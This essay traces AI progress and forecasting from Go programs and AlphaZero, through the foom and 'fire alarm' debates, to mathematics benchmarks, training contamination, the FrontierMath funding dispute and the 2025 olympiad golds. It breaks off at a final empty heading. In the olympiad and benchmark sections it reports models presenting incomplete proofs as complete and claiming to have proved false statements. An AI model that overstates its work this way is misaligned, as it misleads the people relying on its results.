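Eleven weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the journalist George Johnson proposed Go as a harder test in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997). He wrote that a program's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was truly becoming as good as the real thing. A Taiwanese foundation had promised $1.4 million for a program that could do it. The offer expired in 2000, and Go programmers hoped for an extension of a century or two. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told Johnson that a computer victory might take a hundred years or longer.

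In Go, two players take turns placing identical stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to enclose territory and surround each other's stones. A player has about 200 possible moves on average, against 35 in chess. Even with perfect pruning, a program as fast as Deep Blue would have needed more than a week per move to search 12 moves ahead (six by each player), compared with 18 seconds in chess. It would also have had trouble scoring the positions it reached. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but in Go a single stone can turn a large enclosure from safe to lost. Experts look at a group of stones and sense whether it is "alive" or "dead". The engineer David Fotland had tried to put some of this knowledge into his program as 1,100 patterns and about 200 strategic ideas such as "attack a weak group". Hut thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within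 a few months.

Johnson concluded that a Go program would need intuitive knowledge, which he called the hallmark of human intelligence. His argument resembles Hofstadter's old one about chess and has the same gap, because a machine might acquire intuition about Go and nothing else. But Johnson had better grounds, since programmers had already tried brute force and handwritten rules at Go and failed. He was right that a winning program would need a different method.

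Forecasts were still too long in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional. Toby Manning of the British Go Association said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that people had expected to wait another ten years or so. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected at the time that nobody had surveyed the experts properly. Hut had based his forecast on how hard the game seemed, and he was off by eighty years. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had simply extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, about one year too early.

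### AlphaGo's networks and search

DeepMind used neural networks to handle both the number of moves and the scoring of positions. These networks are large formulas whose weights a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) describes two of these networks.

The policy network gave a probability for each possible next move in a position. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves by human experts, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time (the previous record was 44%). The network then played thousands of games against itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves that led to wins more probable. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. It learned from positions in the self-play games and the games' results.

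AlphaGo combined the networks in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of play, choosing at each step the move with the highest search score.
2. When it reaches a position it has not examined before, it estimates who is winning. AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out to the end.
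3. It uses this estimate to update the average result of every move along the line.
4. It repeats this many thousands of times, then plays the move it has tried most often.

A common form of the search score is

*average result + c × P × √N / (1 + n)*

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has tried all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has a P of 0.4 and has won 55% of its 80 tries, so it scores 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60. Move B has a P of 0.2 and has won half of only 4 tries, so it scores 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90, and the search looks at B next. If B still wins only half the time after twenty tries, its bonus falls to about 0.10 and A draws level. An untried move with a P of 0.0001 gets a bonus of only 0.001. Most of the 200 possible moves are like this, so the search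 hardly spends any time on them.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, although Fan won two of five faster, informal games. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, told Nature he would still bet on the human in the coming match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo won that match 4–1 in March 2016. Commentators were especially struck by move 37 of the second game, which Google estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The search can still reach such moves. In the example, an untried move with that probability would have a bonus of 0.1 after a million tries of the others, enough for the search to start considering it. Lee won the fourth game with a move that Google rated as equally unlikely.

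### Learning without human games

AlphaGo still relied on people, since it was first trained on human games and its search used some handcrafted features. Gary Marcus told MIT Technology Review that it was a "carefully structured, modular system" with some hand-engineering. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules and random play. It used no human games, handcrafted features or quick play-outs, and it combined AlphaGo's two networks into one.

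AlphaGo Zero learned by imitating its own search. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but the search spent 60% of its tries on that move. Training then pushes the network's 10% towards 60%. The network also predicts the result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. If it predicted 0.2 and the player won, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training reduces it. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network better examples to imitate. People supply none of these examples, but training requires rules that determine the legal moves and the winner.

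After three days of this, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, while the earlier version used 48, according to Scientific American.

Two months later Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed most of what was still specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a rotated Go board is the same position, and it assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss. Their new program, AlphaZero, assumed neither, so it could also learn chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It used almost the same settings for all three games. These were its results in matches of 100 games:

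| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but 5,000 TPUs were generating its practice games, and a single TPU would have needed more than two years. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million. It had learned for itself which moves deserved attention, and so was the selective kind of champion that Simon had once expected.

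### Whether a general method meant more

Before the Lee match, Silver and Hassabis argued that AlphaGo was most significant for using general machine-learning techniques instead of handcrafted rules. They hoped the same methods would one day help with climate modelling and the analysis of disease. Nielsen (2016), in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, thought AlphaGo mattered more than Deep Blue because it had captured elements of human intuition. If a machine could learn intuition for Go from examples, it might learn other kinds of intuition the same way.

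DeepMind did not conclude that AGI was close. After the match, Google wrote that it was still "a long way" from a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks. Langford's *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* replied to a claim on the website Slashdot that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. Langford doubted that AlphaGo's method would extend even to other board games, because researchers had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search was unusually effective in Go. AlphaZero later showed that the method did extend to at least chess and shogi.

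AlphaZero did less to answer the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told Johnson, for a follow-up article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, that AlphaGo could not generalise even to games similar to Go but with different rules. AlphaZero's training procedure could handle other rules, but Silver and colleagues had to train a separate copy from scratch for each game, so what one copy learned about Go did not help another play chess. Brundage had already argued in early 2016 that DeepMind was developing general methods for building narrow systems, and that progress in that direction need not bring general systems much closer.

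In the same article, Hut admitted that he had been "way off", and Johnson withdrew his claim that a Go victory would show AI becoming as good as the real thing. This looks like the AI effect, because Johnson had named the test in advance and changed his mind after a machine passed it. But Mitchell's reason for discounting the result would have been just as good in 1997, and anyone could check it by having AlphaGo play a different game.

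Brundage also questioned how much of the advance came from DeepMind's ideas. The largest version in the published tests ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program, and a team of 15 to 20 people had built it. Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between a strong amateur and a professional. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about three games in four. Smaller teams, including one or two people at Facebook, had also made rapid progress with neural networks in the preceding months. Brundage concluded that the win was impressive but less sudden than it looked. The same figures also gave a reason to expect faster progress elsewhere. If more hardware could take a program across most of the range of human skill, that range must be fairly narrow, and machines might cross it quickly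 in other fields too.

Littman (2016), in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, argued that machines would probably replace people in any well-defined task, because a specialised tool doesn't have to be good at anything else, just as a hoe digs up roots better than a hand does. On this view, a machine was going to beat people at Go whether or not AGI was near, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Littman was right to separate skill at a precisely specified task from general intelligence. The claim about specialisation held up less well, since AlphaZero beat Stockfish even though people had built far more knowledge of chess into Stockfish.

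In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AlphaGo Is Not AI* (2016), the roboticist Jean-Christophe Baillie argued that the whole approach lacked something an AGI needs, the ability to develop its own meaning for whatever it encounters. If the designer provides the meaning instead, the program has only a narrow field of expertise. Synced's *Why AlphaGo is not AI* (2017), a summary of the essay, compares such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Under the slogan "There is no AI without robotics," Baillie proposed giving programs a body that could act in the world.

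Language models have since become a strong counterexample to the prediction about narrowness. They learned mostly from text, without bodies, and can discuss almost any subject. The argument about meaning persists, and Harnad's blog post *Vector Grounding?* applies it to ChatGPT, arguing that words cannot all get their meaning from other words. That may be correct, but it no longer helps much in predicting what a language model will fail to do.

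### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero reopened an argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the possibility of one AI system improving so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky put more weight on the basic design of the system.

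Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. One laboratory had built it from a few simple parts. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn it.

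Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists and for fitting lines to data. None had led to AGI. Useful software mostly consists of complicated combinations of such tools, and the human brain may too, so finding one more tool gave little evidence about how many were still missing. Hanson thought that progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

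In terms of likelihood ratios, Hanson argued that a program like AlphaGo Zero would appear now and then even if AGI needed hundreds of separate tools. This is a good objection to treating a single program as strong evidence, but it is weaker against a trend. A reader of the exchange suggested the right trend to look for, which is AI systems becoming steadily more capable without becoming more complicated.

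Language models have largely fitted that description. The same basic design handles translation, programming and mathematics, and developers have improved it mainly with more data, computing power and training, not by adding a separate component for each subject. This favours Yudkowsky, and Hanson's "centuries" now looks much too long. But Hanson was closer to the truth on two points. The models start by learning from accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did without, and no laboratory has left the others far behind.

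### No fire alarm

Days before the AlphaGo Zero announcement, Yudkowsky published an essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room while students filled out a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky inferred that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everybody leave without embarrassment, and he predicted that no milestone would ever do this for AGI.

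One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that inventions can seem distant even to their inventors. In 1901, two years before he helped achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. Another reason was that researchers judge how far off an advance is by how difficult their work feels with current tools, and work at the frontier always feels difficult. Yudkowsky also described a selection effect, in which the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Sceptics can therefore always say the task was easier than it looked, and they will often be right.

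In the essay, Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue had mostly shown that a computer could win at chess without techniques that generalise, while AlphaGo had mostly shown that existing techniques went further towards generality than he had expected. But he said nobody could know whether a Go victory reliably comes ten years before AGI, because we have not watched a thousand Earths go through the same events. In March 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's victory, AGI had not arrived by most definitions, though AI could do much more than play games.

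Yudkowsky was right that people would go on disagreeing. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has passed several proposed tests, including Go, without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. But this disagreement isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive, because Yudkowsky predicted it whether AGI is near or far. He also goes too far when he says that no sign short of AGI itself could show that AGI is two, five or ten years away. The smoke experiment explains why a crowd may not act on a sign, but it doesn't show that all signs are equally weak. Yudkowsky himself assumes that some are stronger than others when he compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo.

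### What carried over to language models

Training language models on mathematics resembles training the original AlphaGo more than training AlphaGo Zero. The model first learns to predict the next word of human text, as AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict the next human move. Reinforcement learning then rewards right answers, as it rewarded wins in Go. So the part of DeepMind's argument about learning methods has held up well, although the resemblance was much harder to see in 2016.

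Tree search has been less important for language models. They usually write one long chain of reasoning or make several separate attempts, partly because it is hard to evaluate an unfinished argument. Search was more useful in formal mathematics, where DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's algorithm in 2024 and used Lean to check its proofs.

Starting from random play has not worked for language. The rules of Go determine a winner even when both players are terrible, but no rule determines which of two random strings of letters is better. Hassabis, quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, said in 2018 that board games were "quite easy in some ways" because it is clear how one state leads to the next. Silver said in Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* (2017) that real-world tasks would require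 learning from less data and working out the rules. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero learned games without being given the rules, but those games still had a score.

Mathematics in Lean is more like Go than most work is, because it has fixed rules and results can be checked automatically. But self-play gives a Go program an opponent of exactly its own strength, so the practice gets harder as the program improves. In mathematics, developers have to find or generate problems of the right difficulty.

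## Mathematics benchmarks and the problem of training exposure

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text, which can include the problems researchers later test them on. Researchers call this training exposure, or contamination. When it happens, a high score may reflect memory and be a poor guide to how the model would do on a new problem. Game programs did not raise this doubt. AlphaGo, for example, could not have memorised its games against Lee Sedol, because nobody had played them before.

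### From school arithmetic to research problems

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of about 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In an example from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and solvers must work out how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). By June 2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K.

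MATH, from the same year, contains problems from school mathematics contests. One is to find how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power exactly when n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors above 1. Scores on MATH rose much faster than forecasters had expected. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) described both GSM8K and MATH as effectively "solved".

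The research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 as a much harder test. It has several hundred original problems, nearly all unpublished. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. For each problem, the model submits a short program that returns the answer, and gets one point or none.

One of the public sample problems asks for a polynomial p of degree 19 for which the equation p(x) = p(y) breaks up into at least three curves, not all of them straight lines. A few more conditions leave only one such polynomial, and the solver must calculate p(19). The polynomial is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, and a solver who recognises this can easily find the answer. It is the twentieth number in the sequence 2, 19, 359, 6,802, …, where each number is 19 times the previous one minus the one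 before that. The answer has 25 digits, so nobody will guess it by chance, but a solver who merely suspects that no other polynomial qualifies gets the same point as one who proves it.

FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to early graduate level. Tier 4, added in 2025, had 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. Epoch AI thought some of them might remain "unsolved by AI for decades" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026).

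### How exposure raises a score

Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems of some kind and has memorised the answers to 30% of a test. It gets all the memorised problems right and 60% of the others, so it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. The extra 12 points would disappear on a test of new problems.

The simplest kind of exposure is a verbatim copy of a test problem in the training data. Developers often delete training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but they can miss some copies. Researchers can check for copies by giving the model the beginning of a problem and seeing whether it writes the rest, or by measuring the probability the model assigns to the exact wording.

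A filter that looks for matching words misses paraphrases of benchmark problems, including translations and versions with different names. A model that has learned from these paraphrases may be unable to recite the original, so a recitation test can miss them too. To detect their effect, researchers write new problems of the same difficulty, or change the names and numbers in the old ones, and check whether the model's score drops.

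Developers can also train a model on thousands of problems of the same type as those on the test, without including any actual test problem. Researchers can't detect this by changing the numbers in the test problems, because the method the model learned still works. They have to change a problem's structure, such as by adding a step or an irrelevant fact, or ask for a proof instead of a number. It is also less clear that this kind of training makes a score misleading than training on the test problems themselves, since students prepare for exams in much the same way.

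### Fresh and altered school problems

The best-known tests for training exposure to GSM8K date from 2024 and cover models that are now obsolete. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. They matched the new problems to GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than chance. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

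Some newer models scored lower on the fresh problems than on GSM8K, the worst by about 8 percentage points. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size, while the leading models of the day showed little or none. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to have larger gaps if they assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, though the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large gap showed little sign of having seen the test problems. It may have learned from similar material, or its developers may have chosen among versions of the model by their GSM8K scores.

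Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They made other versions harder by adding relevant clauses. They also added clauses that look relevant but make no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. These are the percentages of right answers for four of the models:

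| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data. The drops in the second column are weak support for this. Other researchers argued for a different statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops would not be significant under it. The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, which suggests that the models had learned to use every number because school problems usually require it. But the stronger models lost less accuracy, and adding two relevant clauses hardly affected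 o1-preview. The weakness would probably not shrink so quickly if language models could only imitate.

By October 2026, researchers were using strong models to find mistakes in these templates. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) extended the templates to 15 languages in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 20 versions of each problem and reviewed the template whenever it gave a wrong answer, in case the question was flawed. One question asked "how much more likely" one dice result was than another, which could mean a ratio or a difference.

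### Reciting MATH from memory

The clearest evidence of verbatim exposure comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested Alibaba's Qwen models on the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used selection from MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the remaining 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the partial text. For Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model completed no problem exactly and answered only 2% correctly. Given the same 60% of the text, it could complete a fifth of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a US school contest, but none from the 2025 AIME.

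Wu and colleagues also explained an earlier finding that Qwen models improved on MATH even when reinforcement learning used random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they should not teach any mathematics. They suspected that the training only made memorised answers easier to retrieve. To test this, they generated long arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made the model worse.

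These experiments used small models, and the clean test covered only arithmetic. Still, they give reason to doubt Qwen's MATH scores. They also support the training method, because reinforcement learning with correct rewards improved the model on problems it could not have memorised.

### Proofs at the 2025 US olympiad

A new contest is a convenient source of fresh problems. Petrov and colleagues began testing models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the release of its six problems. Each model attempted every problem four times. Four judges with olympiad experience graded the proofs, with two judges assigned to each problem. Each proof could earn up to seven points, for a maximum total of 42.

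Most of the models scored below 5%. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.9 points, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 did best with 12.6 points, or 30%, but it came out two months after the contest, so its training data could have included the problems. The models nearly always presented their attempts as complete solutions. They noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general, or called a crucial step trivial.

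Some errors came from the models' training. Reinforcement learning on final answers requires an answer that a program can find, so models learn to put it in a box. On one problem, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then put only 2 in the box.

The problems in the study by Petrov and colleagues were new, but they also required proofs, while the contests on which these models had done well required only a number. People often cite the study as proof that the high contest scores came from memorisation. However, a model could have earned those scores without memorising answers and still failed here because nobody had trained it to write proofs. The study mostly describes failures in proof writing, such as unjustified steps.

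In July 2025 xAI reported that its Grok 4 Heavy had scored 62% on the same six problems. However, people had been discussing solutions online since March, and Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* pointed out that xAI had graded the proofs itself. The next year's olympiad was a better comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on it, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the test platform MathArena. A jury of language models graded these proofs, and people then checked them all. Contests at other levels, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, also provided fresh tests.

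### The FrontierMath dispute

When FrontierMath launched, the leading models solved under 2% of its problems. A month later OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the funding, which many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had access to their solutions, except for a planned set of 50. Under the contract, Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and people at OpenAI denied having trained on it. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the affair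 the "collapse" of the benchmark and quoted Epoch's lead mathematician, who admitted that the institute had not yet verified the 25% score.

As of September 2025, no model had reached 25% in Epoch's own tests. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 came closest with 24.83%, and the released version of o3 ranked fifth. The 25% that OpenAI announced came from an earlier version of o3 run in its own setup, so the lower scores in Epoch's tests do not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But nobody outside OpenAI could check, which was reason enough to give the 25% little weight.

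### Tier 4 and the held-out problems

Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best Tier 4 score in July 2025 was 6.3%, or three of 48 problems, and that most leading models solved none. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In May 2026 the AI co-mathematician, a system of AI agents built to assist mathematicians, reached 48%. Epoch's staff typed in the problems themselves, and the developers could not watch. The system could use unlimited computing, so its score is not strictly comparable with the others.

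In June 2026 Epoch announced that 42% of FrontierMath problems had contained errors. It corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 43 in Tier 4, two of them public. In September GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, or 97.6% (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%). The best score fourteen months earlier had been 6.3%.

Epoch can test for exposure directly because OpenAI has never had all the problems. On Tier 4, OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 28 of the original 48 private problems, and Epoch held out the other 20. On Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI had all the statements but not the last 53 solutions. If OpenAI's models were drawing on memorised solutions, they should do worse where OpenAI had none. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

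| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. A difference of ten percentage points on 53 problems amounts to about five problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* had found a similar result for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems over two runs, five of them held out.

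GPT-6 Astra's score probably owes little to memorised solutions. If OpenAI's access had not changed, the company had never been given at least 13 of the 41 problems, and Astra missed at most one of those. Epoch's correction of the benchmark provides some indirect evidence too. A model that had memorised the answer key would have reproduced its mistakes, and should have fallen in the rankings once Epoch fixed them. But scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

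Keeping benchmark problems private does not stop models from finding shortcuts in published work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems on the easier tiers that no other model had. Epoch allows models to look things up, as mathematicians do, so the score is still genuine. But a problem with a published shortcut is easier than its author believed.

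### A false score and a narrow skill

Critics of benchmarks often conflate two objections. One is that the score is inflated, meaning the model would do worse on new problems of the same kind. The other is that the score is accurate but the skill is narrow. Deep Blue, for example, could beat Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else.

The two objections call for different evidence. A score inflated by training exposure is unreliable even as a measure of the model's mathematical ability, and testing the model on fresh problems can reveal the inflation. Qwen's MATH results failed this test. The strongest models of 2026 have passed it on the olympiad and on Tier 4, so training exposure is no longer a good general explanation for their success.

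Fresh problems are a much weaker test of narrowness, because a familiar method can solve a new problem of a familiar type. In 2025 Epoch AI studied how Grok 4 earned its high scores on contests with numerical answers. One problem takes the parabola y = x² − 4, rotates it by 60° about the origin and asks where the two curves meet in a certain quadrant. A clever contestant notices that a reflection has the same effect here and only needs to intersect the parabola with a straight line. Grok 4, like other models, wrote out the rotated equation, substituted one curve into the other and solved an equation of degree four. Epoch called this "grinding". The method is sound and gives the right answer, but the score does little to show whether the model could solve a problem that required a new idea.

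Later results show that such limits can be real but short-lived. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) consists of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, so there was no published answer to memorise. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly full marks on Tier 4, scored 3%. Part of the difference is that every Tier 4 problem has an author who already knows a solution, and the answer need only be a number. Yet a later update from Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved, a count that includes solutions by people as well as by AI.

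Models also remain weak at recognizing false statements, a skill that none of these scores measure. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that when MathArena gave models false statements based on recent research papers, the models frequently claimed to have proved them. Benchmarks whose questions all have answers cannot detect this weakness, even if the questions are new.

The natural way to test whether a model's ability is limited to mathematics is to give it other work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's mathematics index with 170 points but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167. The gap is small, and programming is a mild test because programs can check much of the work, as in mathematics.

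## The 2025 olympiad gold medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for students who have not yet started university. Each country sends up to six contestants. They sit two sessions of four and a half hours each, with three problems per session. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Solutions have to be proofs, and mathematicians grade them. If a problem asks for a number, a contestant who finds it but can't prove it is right gets at most one point, according to Epoch AI's pre-contest guide (2025).

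Each session usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem. A good mathematics undergraduate may find the easy ones (problems 1 and 4) routine, but even professional mathematicians sometimes fail to solve the hard ones (problems 3 and 6). About 8% of contestants win gold, and the cutoff depends on how contestants score that year. Epoch AI therefore warned that a gold medal for an AI could mean very different things, depending on whether the problems happened to suit it.

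### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the olympiad. One of them, AlphaProof, applied AlphaZero's training method to Lean and worked on the non-geometry problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof to practise on. Even a wrong translation was a usable exercise, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it and Lean would check the result.

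At the contest, the system worked like this:

1. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand.
2. Where a problem asked for an answer, such as all functions with some property, another language model suggested hundreds of candidates. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.
3. AlphaProof then trained on variants of the problem, including simpler and more general versions, until it could prove the original. This took two to three days per problem.

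AlphaProof solved three problems, including the sixth, which only five of the 609 contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translation, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). It added a point that created the similar triangles the proof needed. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the system solved 84% of the geometry problems from the previous 25 olympiads. Together the two systems scored 28 points, one short of gold.

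This was a large advance in automated proof, but weak evidence about AGI, because neither system could do anything except mathematics. The proof of the sixth problem was also less impressive than the score. People solve it by establishing general properties of an unknown function and building on them. AlphaProof applied the given condition repeatedly until it had covered every case. Epoch AI thought most mathematicians would consider this approach a dead end for interesting problems. AlphaProof solved neither problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, which often requires a new idea. It could solve about three quarters of past olympiad problems in number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

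### Two scores of 35

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini Deep Think model. Both models read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. Only 26 of about 630 students did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), an interview with Alexander Wei and Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI. *MathArena* (2025) reports that the models then available to the public scored below 40% on the same problems.

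The olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, called them clear and precise. OpenAI had three former medallists mark each of its proofs and required them to agree. It also published the proofs. No one has found an error in them, but they are strangely written, in clipped half-sentences. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a collection of reactions with commentary, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis comparing them to a talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances to himself.

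How the models produced the proofs is less certain. The organisers said they could not verify how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced. The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, listed ways to make the contest easier for a human team. The team's leader could give the students several days, rewrite the questions, let all six work together, drop hints, submit only the best of their solutions, or quietly withdraw if they did badly. A team that might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could then reliably win gold.

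DeepMind's 2024 entry had extra time and rewritten questions. Its 2025 entry had neither, but Google gave the model general hints about olympiad problems and good solutions to other problems, and the model explored several approaches in parallel. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access, but did not say whether it ran many copies of the model and chose among their proofs. These details matter a great deal for comparing models with each other or with students, but less for judging whether a machine can solve such problems at all. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* points out that nearly all high-school students would still score zero even with most of Tao's concessions.

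### Five manageable problems and a brutal one

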